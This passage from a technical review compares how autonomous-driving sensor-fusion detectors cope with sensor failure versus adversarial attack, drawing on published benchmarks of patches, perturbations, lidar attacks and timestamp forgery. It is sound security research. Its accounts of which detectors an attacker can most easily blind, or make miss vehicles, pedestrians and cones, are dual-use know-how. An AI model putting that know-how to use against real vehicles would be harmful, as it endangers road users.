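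The Cruise recall concerned software, not a broken sensor, but a car with a failed sensor must also either stop in its lane or pull over, and it has less information to decide with. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, provided that the car can detect what is around and beneath it.

The new UN rules may not lead to reports of many such cases. In a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE interprets the rules as requiring a report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when it stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way.

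## Should tolerance of failure carry over to attack in principle?

Tolerance of failure should carry over to attacks that merely reproduce a fault, such as blinding the lidar. It may not carry over to attacks that feed a sensor false data, because a detector can pass every failure test and still have a weakness that only an attacker would find.

### Two definitions and one firm link

Let M(a) be a detector's mAP on a test set after some alteration a of the sensor data. Failure tolerance is the average score over a fixed distribution of faults, in which fault c has the weight p_c. Attack tolerance is the lowest score over $\mathcal{A}$, the set of everything the attacker can do:

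$$T_{\text{failure}} = \sum_c p_c\,M(c), \qquad T_{\text{attack}} = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} M(a)$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, draw the same distinction for image classifiers. They define robustness to corruption as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted roughly by how often each occurs in the real world, and robustness to attack as the lowest accuracy over small changes tailored to the classifier.

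Calling a detector "robust to attack" means little without a definition of $\mathcal{A}$ that covers which sensors the attacker can reach, how much of the data they can change and what they know about the network. The attacker can choose a different change for each scene, so $a$ stands for a whole plan of attack rather than one fixed pattern.

One link between the two quantities always holds. If the attacker can cause fault c, then c belongs to $\mathcal{A}$, and the lowest score in a set can't exceed any score in it:

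$$c \in \mathcal{A} \;\Rightarrow\; T_{\text{attack}} \le M(c)$$

In the comparison by Park and colleagues, CMT scores 61.7 mAP when all six camera images are black. An attacker who can black out all six cameras can therefore hold CMT to 61.7 mAP or less. The score under the strongest attack might be slightly or far lower, because the same attacker might also be able to show the cameras images that reduce accuracy more than black ones do.

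| What the attacker can do | CMT under attack (mAP) | BEVFusion-MIT under attack (mAP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black out all cameras | at most 61.7 | at most 58.8 |
| Remove all lidar points | at most 38.3 | at most 0.2 |
| Put a sticker on another car | no limit from these tests | no limit from these tests |

A failure benchmark can thus show that a detector is weak against such an attacker, but not that it is strong. BEVFusion-MIT's score of 0.2 shows that it is weak, while CMT's 61.7 leaves the question almost entirely open. The last row doesn't even give an upper limit on performance under attack, because a sticker can't black out six cameras.

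High failure scores are still worth having. Against someone who can only silence the lidar, CMT's 38.3 is much better protection than BEVFusion-MIT's 0.2.

A published score under attack is also an upper limit on attack tolerance, because researchers try only some of the attacks in $\mathcal{A}$ and a stronger one may exist.

### A closer link for random noise

For one kind of damage, random noise, the link is much tighter. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a linear classifier, whose boundary between right and wrong answers is a flat plane. Suppose that noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value causes errors at a rate μ. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

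$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.23. A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and noise of this strength typically moves it a distance of 5.54. The attacker needs less than a twentieth of that, because random noise goes mostly sideways and the attacker heads straight for the plane.

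Neural networks aren't linear, but Ford and colleagues found that several image classifiers came close to this prediction. For images that are already noisy, the same expression is provably an upper limit on the median distance to the nearest error, for any network. Doubling that limit from 0.23 would require cutting the error rate in noise from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

The theorem applies more to grainy night images than to the failures in fusion benchmarks, because a dead lidar or a muddy lens does not make a small random change to every value. For these failures too, errors under accidental damage prove that a detector is vulnerable to attack, but a low error rate does not show whether an attack would succeed.

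### Why tolerance might carry over

Sensor-dropout training teaches a detector to find objects from images when lidar data are absent, so an attacker who erases a pedestrian from the point cloud may also have to alter the images. However, the training doesn't teach the detector to favor the images when the lidar appears to work but shows an empty road.

Separate branches offer firmer protection. MoME's lidar decoder reads no camera tokens, so an attacker who alters the images cannot change the boxes it computes. If an outside check switched MoME to this decoder whenever someone attacked the cameras, its score would stay near the 63.6 mAP it reaches with black images. That score would be a lower limit on attack tolerance, which no failure benchmark can provide. BEVFusion-MIT has no such separation, so a false camera feature can affect every nearby box.

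But the lower limit depends entirely on the switch. If the attacker can influence which decoder is chosen, or if the attack goes unnoticed, the separation gives no protection.

### Why it might not

A network can learn to recognise a missing sensor from a few examples, because black images, empty point clouds and late messages differ plainly from normal data. An attacker can try to produce data that look normal, with typical brightness, the right number of points and a valid timestamp. If this succeeds, the detector will not apply what it has learned about missing data.

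The sensors may still disagree, but, as with accidental faults, two sensors alone can't show which one is wrong. If the camera shows a pedestrian and the lidar doesn't, the pedestrian may be a picture on the back of a van, or the lidar may have missed a real person in dark clothes.

Tolerance of failure can even make one kind of attack easier. To keep working without lidar, a detector has to accept an object on the word of the cameras alone, which also lets the cameras assert an object that isn't there. Two simple rules show the conflict:

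| Rule for reporting an object | One sensor has failed | Attacker hides a real object from one sensor | Attacker fakes an object in one sensor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either sensor is enough | reports the object | reports the object | reports the fake |
| Both sensors must agree | misses the object | misses the object | ignores the fake |

Detectors do better in failure tests if they accept an object that only one sensor detects. This also helps when an attacker hides an object from one sensor, but it lets in fake objects that appear in only one. Whether tolerance of failure carries over to attack therefore depends partly on what the attacker wants. Fake objects matter too, since a car that brakes hard for nothing on a motorway may cause a crash.

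A detector could avoid the conflict by rejecting camera-only detections unless the lidar is known to be off. But it would then miss real objects in normal driving, such as the traffic cones that only the camera detector found in the comparison by Cao and colleagues. With radar as a third sensor, the car could require any two sensors to agree, which handles all three columns of the table. Once one of the three has failed, though, the car must again choose between accepting detections from a single sensor and requiring both remaining sensors to agree.

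### A router that has seen only missing sensors

These arguments suggest how MoME would handle an attacked image, though this is an inference, not a measured result. MoME's router was trained only on intact and missing sensors. An attacked image is still present and looks mostly normal, so the router will probably treat the camera as healthy and send most queries to the joint decoder, whose training gave it no reason to discount an image. The lidar decoder, which the attack can't affect, would then go largely unused.

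The router is a network that reads image features, so an attacker who knows its weights could also try to manipulate its choice of decoder. Sending a query to the camera decoder would remove the lidar's influence on that box. A cruder attack, such as a large opaque sticker, might work less well because the sticker could resemble mud, and mud makes the router send some queries to the lidar decoder.

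A router trained on misleading data as well as missing data might behave differently. The inference is about how MoME's router learned to choose a decoder, so it isn't evidence against separate decoders themselves.

### What image classifiers show

Researchers have studied the question for longer in image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. These studies test whether training against accidental damage helps against attack, but they can't test the arguments about disagreeing sensors because a classifier has only one input.

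Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, trained copies of ResNet-18, a standard classifier, to sort photographs into five groups of animals. One copy trained on ten common perturbations, including noise, blur, covered areas and reduced contrast. Others trained on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes computed to cause errors. The FGSM method computes these changes in one step, and PGD uses several smaller steps.

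The scores are retention ratios computed from accuracy. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the change to the input using the network under attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker computes it using a different network and hopes that it also works on the network under attack.

| Training | Common perturbations, mean | White-box FGSM | White-box PGD | Black-box FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
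| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Common perturbations | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| FGSM examples | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| PGD examples | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.98 |

The second row matters most for fusion detectors. Training on common perturbations removed most of the damage those perturbations cause but left the scores under attack unchanged, even against the weaker black-box attack. Laugros and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent, and they report the same for the larger ResNet-50.

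"Independent" is too strong for the other direction. Training on PGD examples left the mean at 0.85, but scores rose for noise (0.81 to 0.95) and blur (0.78 to 0.94) and fell for contrast (0.87 to 0.75), brightness (0.94 to 0.87) and translation (0.89 to 0.81). The gains and losses happen to cancel in this set of ten, but a benchmark with more kinds of noise and blur would have shown a benefit.

Ford and colleagues also found that training against attacks helped with noise and blur but reduced accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%.

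Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that some robustness to accidental damage carried over to attack. Training ResNet-50 with random noise raised its accuracy under a small white-box attack from 18.1% to 28.1%. A network trained against attacks reached 58.5%, so noise training gave about a quarter of the improvement that training against attacks did.

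The size of the attack probably explains much of the difference from the results of Laugros and colleagues. Rusak and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel value by 0.1% of its full range, while Laugros and colleagues allowed between 0.5% and 5%. Training on random damage may move errors slightly farther from the clean image, which would be enough to stop only the smallest attacks.

Studies disagreed for years about the reverse, whether training against attacks helps with corrupted images. Rusak and colleagues found that a network trained against attacks scored 29.1% on corrupted images, while an ordinary one scored 39.2%. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) traced much of the disagreement to the strength of the attacks used in training. On corrupted versions of the small images in CIFAR-10, an ordinary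 network scored 74.6%. Training against changes of up to 1/255 of the pixel range raised this to 82.7%, but the usual limit of 8/255 gave only 73.8%. On larger images, even well-chosen limits added less than one percentage point.

Whether one kind of robustness carries over to the other also depends on the type of network. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, compared 55 classifiers and found that training against attacks usually made a network worse on naturally altered images. ResNet-50's score on corrupted images fell from 23.3 to 15.3. The main exception was the plain vision transformer, whose mid-sized version rose from 34.3 to 36.6.

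*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) provides the evidence closest to object detection. It tested 61 detectors that draw 2D boxes in images. Scores under corruption rose with scores on clean images but showed no correlation with scores under attack. This evidence is weaker than the number of detectors suggests, because the main comparison uses each detector's score on its worst corruption. Nearly all the detectors failed almost completely on some kinds of motion blur and fog, so there was little variation to correlate.

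*Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) reports that across 6,466 small network designs, accuracy under attack correlated fairly well with accuracy under every type of corruption except contrast. These networks were all trained against attacks and differed only in design, so the correlation may arise because a better design does better at everything. The result therefore doesn't contradict Laugros and colleagues, who kept the design fixed and changed the training.

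Without training on attacks, a model's accuracy under attack may be too low to vary with its tolerance of failure. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes vision transformers with a progressively narrower internal layer. As the layer narrowed, accuracy on corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, while accuracy under attack was low from the start and stayed low. Sensor-dropout training doesn't include attacks either, so a fusion detector trained only this way may well start with similarly low accuracy under attack.

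## What do detectors tested under both failure and attack show?

A detector that tolerates sensor failure well doesn't reliably tolerate attack well. In the few studies that allow a comparison, detectors rank in the same order under failure and attack for some attacks, and in the reverse order for others. None of these studies tests a fusion detector trained to work without one of its sensors, though that would be the most useful comparison.

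### Seven detectors on the same scenes

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the fullest test in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*. They tested five camera-only detectors and two fusion detectors under both failure and attack on the nuScenes validation set. Four of the seven place image features on a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid, and each can be compared with a detector that doesn't: BEVDet and BEVDepth with FCOS3D, BEVFormer with DETR3D, and BEVFusion-MIT with TransFusion.

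The failure test used 12 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur and low contrast, at the third of five severities. All the attacks were white-box. In the perturbation attacks below, each pixel value could change by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little to see. The patches were small squares that covered 10% of each object in the image, with colours computed separately for every object in every frame. All scores are mAP, and the third column averages the 12 published results:

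| Detector | Clean | Image damage, mean | One-step perturbation | Ten-step perturbation | Patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FCOS3D | 29.8 | 8.2 | 16.9 | 9.3 | 3.9 |
| BEVDet (grid) | 29.2 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| BEVDepth (grid) | 33.2 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| DETR3D | 34.7 | 21.4 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| BEVFormer (grid) | 37.0 | 23.6 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| TransFusion | 67.2 | 66.4 | 60.9 | 48.7 | 46.5 |
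| BEVFusion-MIT (grid) | 68.5 | 65.6 | 48.1 | 30.7 | 29.1 |

Among the camera-only detectors, those with a grid do better than their counterparts under ordinary damage but worse under attack. BEVFormer has the highest camera-only score on both clean and damaged images, but a one-step attack cuts its mAP from 37.0 to 6.3, well below DETR3D's 10.4. (The paper's text gives 6.3 as the result of the ten-step attack, but its full results list 1.6 for that attack.) Under the ten-step attack, both detectors score close to zero, so the difference between them means little. With a perturbation a tenth as large, DETR3D scores 19.5 and BEVFormer 15.7.

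BEVDet and BEVDepth use smaller images than FCOS3D, which might have explained their weakness. Zhu and colleagues retrained both at twice the width and height. Under the ten-step attack, their NDS rose from about 7 to about 11, still far below FCOS3D's 19.1.

The missing-camera test gives less support to the idea that a grid helps with failure. Zhu and colleagues blanked three of the six cameras and scored only objects in the areas where two cameras overlap. BEVFormer scored 37.0 NDS and DETR3D 32.0. But BEVFormer also leads 45.0 to 39.1 on such objects when every camera works. If both tests scored the same objects, each detector kept 82% of its NDS, so BEVFormer's lead with missing cameras comes from its higher clean score.

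### The ranking depends on the attack

Zhu and colleagues also tried patches that can't adapt to each frame. In one test a single patch had to work for a whole class of objects, such as all cars. In another, each object kept the same patches throughout a scene. A rank correlation shows how closely the order of the five camera-only detectors under each attack follows their order under ordinary damage:

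$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n\,(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of detectors and $d_i$ is the difference between detector i's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order. The patches in this table cover 5% of each object's image, or a similarly small part of its surface:

| Attack | Rank correlation with scores under image damage |
| --- | --- |
| Ten-step perturbation | −0.9 |
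| One-step perturbation | −0.3 |
| Patches computed for each object in each frame | −0.1 |
| One patch for each object class | +0.7 |
| Patches that stay the same through a scene | +0.7 |

The two rankings become more alike as the attacker is more constrained. This makes sense, because a pattern that has to work in many images can't exploit the details of any one of them, so its effect is closer to that of ordinary damage. But with only five detectors, a correlation of 0.7 or more in either direction would arise by chance about 23% of the time. The correlation for class-wide patches also drops to 0.0 at a patch size of 10%, although FCOS3D's class-wide scores at 5% and 10% are identical, which looks like a copying error.

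BEVFormer outperforms DETR3D under both kinds of fixed patch. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its use of earlier frames, and they tested that explanation by comparing detectors with and without them. Under patches that stayed the same through a scene, using earlier frames raised NDS from 30.3 to 35.0 for BEVFormer and from 12.7 to 17.5 for BEVDet. Some of that gain may be unrelated to the attacks, since earlier frames also help a detector estimate speed, which counts towards NDS.

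*SABER* (2025) reports that earlier studies found that both BEV grids and multiple frames generally improve robustness to attacks on flat images. The results here support this for multiple frames, but only against fixed patches, and mostly suggest that BEV grids reduce robustness.

Zhu and colleagues looked for the cause in BEVFormer and DETR3D, which use the same type of image encoder. The ten-step attack disturbed the encoders' output almost equally, with a normalised error of 4.80 for BEVFormer and 4.75 for DETR3D, so the difference must arise after the encoder. In the examples they plotted, the attack produced strong signals in empty parts of BEVFormer's grid, and the detector reported objects there. A grid covers all the ground around the car, so it can combine evidence from several blurred images, but it also gives an attacker many empty cells in which to create false objects. The examples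 are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

### Two fusion detectors under camera attack

TransFusion and BEVFusion-MIT keep the same order in every artificial image test, but the gap between them varies enormously. The black-image row comes from Park and colleagues, the makers of MoME, and the others from Zhu and colleagues:

| Change to the images | mAP kept, TransFusion | mAP kept, BEVFusion-MIT |
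| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 98% | 93% |
| Six black images | 92% | 86% |
| One patch per object class, 10% of each object | 97% | 90% |
| One-step perturbation, at most 1 of 255 | 91% | 70% |
| Ten-step perturbation, at most 1 of 255 | 72% | 45% |
| Patches for each object and frame, 10% of each object | 69% | 42% |
| Ten-step perturbation, at most 8 of 255 | 42% | 11% |

An engineer who knew only the first two rows would correctly choose TransFusion as the safer detector under camera attack, but would badly underestimate the danger for both detectors. A difference of five or six points in a failure test does not predict a difference of about 30 under attack. The order also reverses in real night scenes, where BEVFusion-MIT leads by 43.9 mAP to 39.8.

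Both detectors can perform far worse with attacked images than with black ones. TransFusion scores 61.6 mAP with six black images and 28.3 when the ten-step attack changes each pixel by at most 8. BEVFusion-MIT scores 58.8 and 7.5 under the same two conditions. The black-image scores are therefore very loose upper limits on performance under attack.

Zhu and colleagues attribute TransFusion's resistance to its early stage, which proposes objects from lidar features alone, whereas BEVFusion-MIT uses the merged grid. Beemelmanns and colleagues, however, list starting queries from a single sensor among the design choices that reduce robustness to failure. Both can be right, because relying on lidar to propose objects limits the harm a false image can do but leaves the detector unable to propose them when the lidar stops.

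### Attacks on the lidar data

When Zhu and colleagues perturbed only the lidar points, the order reversed and BEVFusion-MIT did better than TransFusion. When they perturbed both sensors, BEVFusion-MIT again tended to be more vulnerable.

The two detectors rank in the same order under accidental lidar damage, though the differences are small. When the lidar lost beams in MultiCorrupt, BEVFusion-MIT kept 67.6% of its NDS and TransFusion kept 63.3%. So, of these two, the detector that coped better with damaged images also coped better with attacked images, and the same was true for lidar. The pattern is weak, because two detectors can fall in the expected order by chance, but it would not be visible in an overall robustness score that averages camera and lidar failures.

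Some attacks reproduce a fault, such as a delay in the lidar data, so testing a detector against that fault also tests it against the attack. Shahriar and colleagues showed on a laboratory automotive network that an attacker can create such delays by forging timestamps. In simulated driving with Autoware, the delays led to collisions and braking for objects that weren't there.

### Six fusion detectors attacked through the camera

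Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, attacked six fusion detectors by changing only the images. They first ran a failure-like test, replacing random pixels or moving random lidar points. As in the failure benchmarks, damaging the lidar data did much more harm than damaging the images, so the camera appeared less important. The image-only attacks still worked on all six detectors.

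One attack digitally added a patch to the recorded front-camera images so that it appeared to be a 2 × 2.5 m patch lying on the road, 7 m ahead of a car waiting at a traffic light. The patch was computed from the first half of the recording and tested on the second half, in which other objects had moved into view. The other attack, also digital, put a patch of about 1 × 1 m on the back of the vehicle ahead to make the detector miss that vehicle.

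Only four of the six detectors also have scores from the camera-drop test of Park and colleagues:

| Detector | mAP kept, six black images | mAP kept, patch on the road | Confidence in the vehicle ahead, before and after the patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TransFusion | 92% | 100% | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 86% | 62% | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 83% | 43% | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| DeepInteraction | 77% | 100% | 0.658 → 0.110 |
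| PointAugmenting | – | 99% | 0.734 → 0.177 |
| UVTR | – | 101% | 0.894 → 0.189 |

PointAugmenting has a score from Yu and colleagues' milder test, in which at least one camera always works, so it can't fill the gap.

Of the four detectors, DeepInteraction loses the most accuracy when all the images go black, but the patch on the road does not affect it. BEVFusion-PKU tolerates black images better but loses more than half of its mAP to the patch, and its average precision for pedestrians falls from 0.990 to 0.242. The three detectors other than DeepInteraction rank in the same order in both tests.

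The detectors rank differently again when the patch is on the vehicle. All six miss the target under Cheng and colleagues' rule that a box counts only if its confidence is at least 0.3. TransFusion, the most tolerant of black images, has the largest drop in score, and BEVFusion-MIT has the smallest. Scores for the other objects hardly change.

These results need some caution because each attack was tested on a single scene. The patch on the road also works only at short range, whereas a black camera affects objects at every distance. In a separate test on BEVFusion-PKU, a larger patch cut mAP by 71% from 8.5 m away, by 9% from 9.5 m and by almost nothing from 10 m. However, the attack still worked in a partly physical test. Cheng and colleagues photographed three people near a real printed patch and substituted the photographs for the dataset's front-camera images. BEVFusion-PKU's average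 confidence in the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217.

### Fusion method or image encoder?

Cheng and colleagues trace the effect of the road patch to the image encoder. Both BEVFusion detectors use the Swin Transformer, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other. TransFusion, DeepInteraction and UVTR use ResNet, a convolutional network that works mainly on small areas of the image, so a patch on the road has less effect on the features of a pedestrian several metres away.

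To check this, they retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet encoder and mapped which image areas influenced its detections most. The sensitive areas shrank from the whole scene to the objects. They compared only these maps and didn't report how the retrained detector performed against the patch, but the change is still good evidence that the encoder matters.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between TransFusion and BEVFusion-MIT under camera attack to how the two detectors combine their sensors. But the detectors also have different image encoders, so part of BEVFusion-MIT's weakness may come from its encoder. The camera-drop test can't reveal that weakness because its black images contain nothing for the encoder to spread across the scene.

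The encoder could also explain why the two studies disagree. Zhu and colleagues found TransFusion much more robust than BEVFusion-MIT to patches on objects, whereas Cheng and colleagues found it slightly less robust. Zhu and colleagues put a patch on every object. If each patch also affects detection of nearby objects, the combined effect of all the patches would weaken a detector with a Swin encoder. The detector would not have this disadvantage when only one vehicle has a patch, as in Cheng and colleagues' test.

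### DeepInteraction and BEVFusion-MIT compared again

A study from November 2026 adds evidence on two of these detectors. Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, inserted simulated traffic cones into nuScenes recordings and altered the cones' colour and shape so that detectors would miss them. They then fed each detector the altered cone in the images only, in the lidar data only, or in both:

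| Altered cone appears in | Confidence kept, DeepInteraction | Confidence kept, BEVFusion-MIT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images only | 9% | 84% |
| Lidar data only | 67% | 54% |
| Both | 3% | 41% |

DeepInteraction depends on images to find these cones, and BEVFusion-MIT depends more on lidar. This matches the camera-drop test, in which DeepInteraction lost more than BEVFusion-MIT, and the result for the patch on the vehicle ahead. Only the patch on the road gives the opposite result. For this pair, the camera-drop test predicts which detector is weaker when an attacker changes the object, but not when the attacker changes the background.

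TransFusion doesn't fit that rule, because it tolerated black images best but was affected most by the patch on the vehicle. In the cone test, Cui and colleagues computed a separate cone for each detector, so the two cones may not be equally strong attacks. Detecting cones also depends unusually heavily on the camera, as the comparison of single-sensor detectors on nuScenes showed, so the same test on trucks might give different results.

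### Is a fusion detector safer than a single-sensor one?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, compared fusion with single sensors more directly. They built four versions of the 2D detector YOLOv4 and tested them on 202 scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset. On clean data, the image-only version scored 0.322 mAP, the lidar-only version 0.238, and the two fusion versions 0.361 and 0.350. When an attacker changed one sensor's data, the fusion versions usually did better than the version that used only that sensor.

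Wang and colleagues attacked two fusion versions. One adds lidar depth to the image as extra channels at the input, and the other merges features from separate encoders. The first was clearly more robust to attacks on the whole image. The early-fusion detectors MVX-Net and PointAugmenting cope badly with lidar loss because they attach image features to lidar points, so they lose the images along with the points. The version that adds depth at the input keeps the complete image, but Wang and colleagues didn't test either version with missing sensors.

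Other results on fusion under attack are mixed. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Sensor Adversarial Traits* that attacks on images alone could make a fusion detector miss real objects or report false ones, despite its lidar. *COMMIT* (2024) tested the late-fusion detector CLOCs against rotation attacks of up to 10 degrees. CLOCs scored 100% on one detection measure, compared with 58% for a camera-only detector and 19% for a lidar-only one. On another measure, CLOCs scored 90% and the lidar-only detector scored 97%.

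Comparing an attacked fusion detector with an attacked camera-only detector is also lenient, because the fusion detector still has good lidar data. A stricter test is to apply Yu and colleagues' requirement for sensor failure to camera attacks, so that an attacked fusion detector should do no worse than a detector that uses lidar alone. TransFusion's lidar-only version scores 65.1 mAP and BEVFusion-MIT's scores 64.7. With class-wide patches over 5% of each object, the fusion detectors score 65.5 and 64.3, so both roughly meet the requirement. Under the ten-step perturbation of at most 1, they score 48.7 and 30.7, far below their lidar-only versions.

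Training against attacks didn't solve the problem for Wang and colleagues. When they trained the better fusion version on attacked images, its clean mAP fell from 0.361 to 0.200, and it became more vulnerable to attacks on the lidar and to all but the strongest attacks on the images. Training on attacks against both sensors together helped a little. Sensor-dropout training, the usual remedy for sensor failure, usually doesn't reduce accuracy on clean data, but these results show no equally easy remedy for attacks.

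*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021) concludes that fusion detectors are vulnerable to attack mainly through their image features. That would mean attacks do the most damage through the camera, even though losing the lidar does more damage when a sensor fails. The results for DeepInteraction fit this, but BEVFusion-MIT lost more confidence when the altered cone appeared in the lidar data. The weaker sensor therefore depends on the detector and the attack.

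### When ordinary blur counts as an attack

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, studied networks that combine cameras with radar, including two object detectors. Their eight camera attacks are seven kinds of blur and one lens distortion. An attacker could cause some of these, for instance by using sound to shake a camera's stabiliser, but none is computed to exploit a particular network. Most affect a detector in the same way as a dirty lens or a vibrating mount.

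The results therefore say more about failure than about attack. They also show how strongly these detectors depend on the camera (mAP × 100):

| Change | RADIANT | CRN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images | 36.3 | 47.3 |
| Strong Gaussian blur | 27.2 | 35.3 |
| Strong vertical motion blur | 27.2 | 35.4 |
| Strong lens distortion | 27.0 | 36.6 |
| Clean radar data | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| 70% of radar points removed | 37.0 | 55.9 |
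| 50% more radar points, all false | 37.2 | 53.7 |

The camera and radar tests have different clean scores, so the two halves of the table can be compared only by how far scores fall from those baselines. By that measure, the camera changes clearly do more harm.

Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's images, and very different changes left almost the same score, about three-quarters of the clean one. This is probably because strong blur of any kind makes that camera useless while the other five keep working, and radar recovers little in front of the car. If so, the score is already about as low as losing the front camera can make it, and a carefully computed attack on that camera could lower it further only by creating false detections or affecting neighbouring views.

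Radar has a secondary role in these detectors, much as the camera does in TransFusion, so their resistance to false radar points partly reflects how little they use radar. TransFusion keeps about 99% of its mAP under ordinary defocus and motion blur, so it would also look robust to camera attack by this study's standard, but the ten-step perturbation leaves it with only 72% of its mAP.

### The detectors nobody has attacked

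As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published an attack on CMT, UniBEV, MetaBEV or MoME, the detectors trained to handle a missing sensor. Attack studies have focused on TransFusion, the two BEVFusion detectors, DeepInteraction and other networks with ordinary training.

Of the fusion detectors that Cheng and colleagues attacked, five have known scores for complete lidar loss, all between 0.0 and 0.2 mAP in the standard test. Because all five fail, comparing them can't show whether tolerance of lidar loss helps against attack. Tolerance of camera loss varies only from 77% to 92% of clean mAP among the four detectors with comparable scores.

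The existing results don't predict how the untested detectors would behave. MoME, for example, uses a convolutional image encoder, which might limit the effect of a patch on the road. But when the sensors appear healthy, nearly all of its queries go to the joint decoder, which can attend to image features from anywhere in the scene, so the patch's effect could spread there even if the encoder kept it local.
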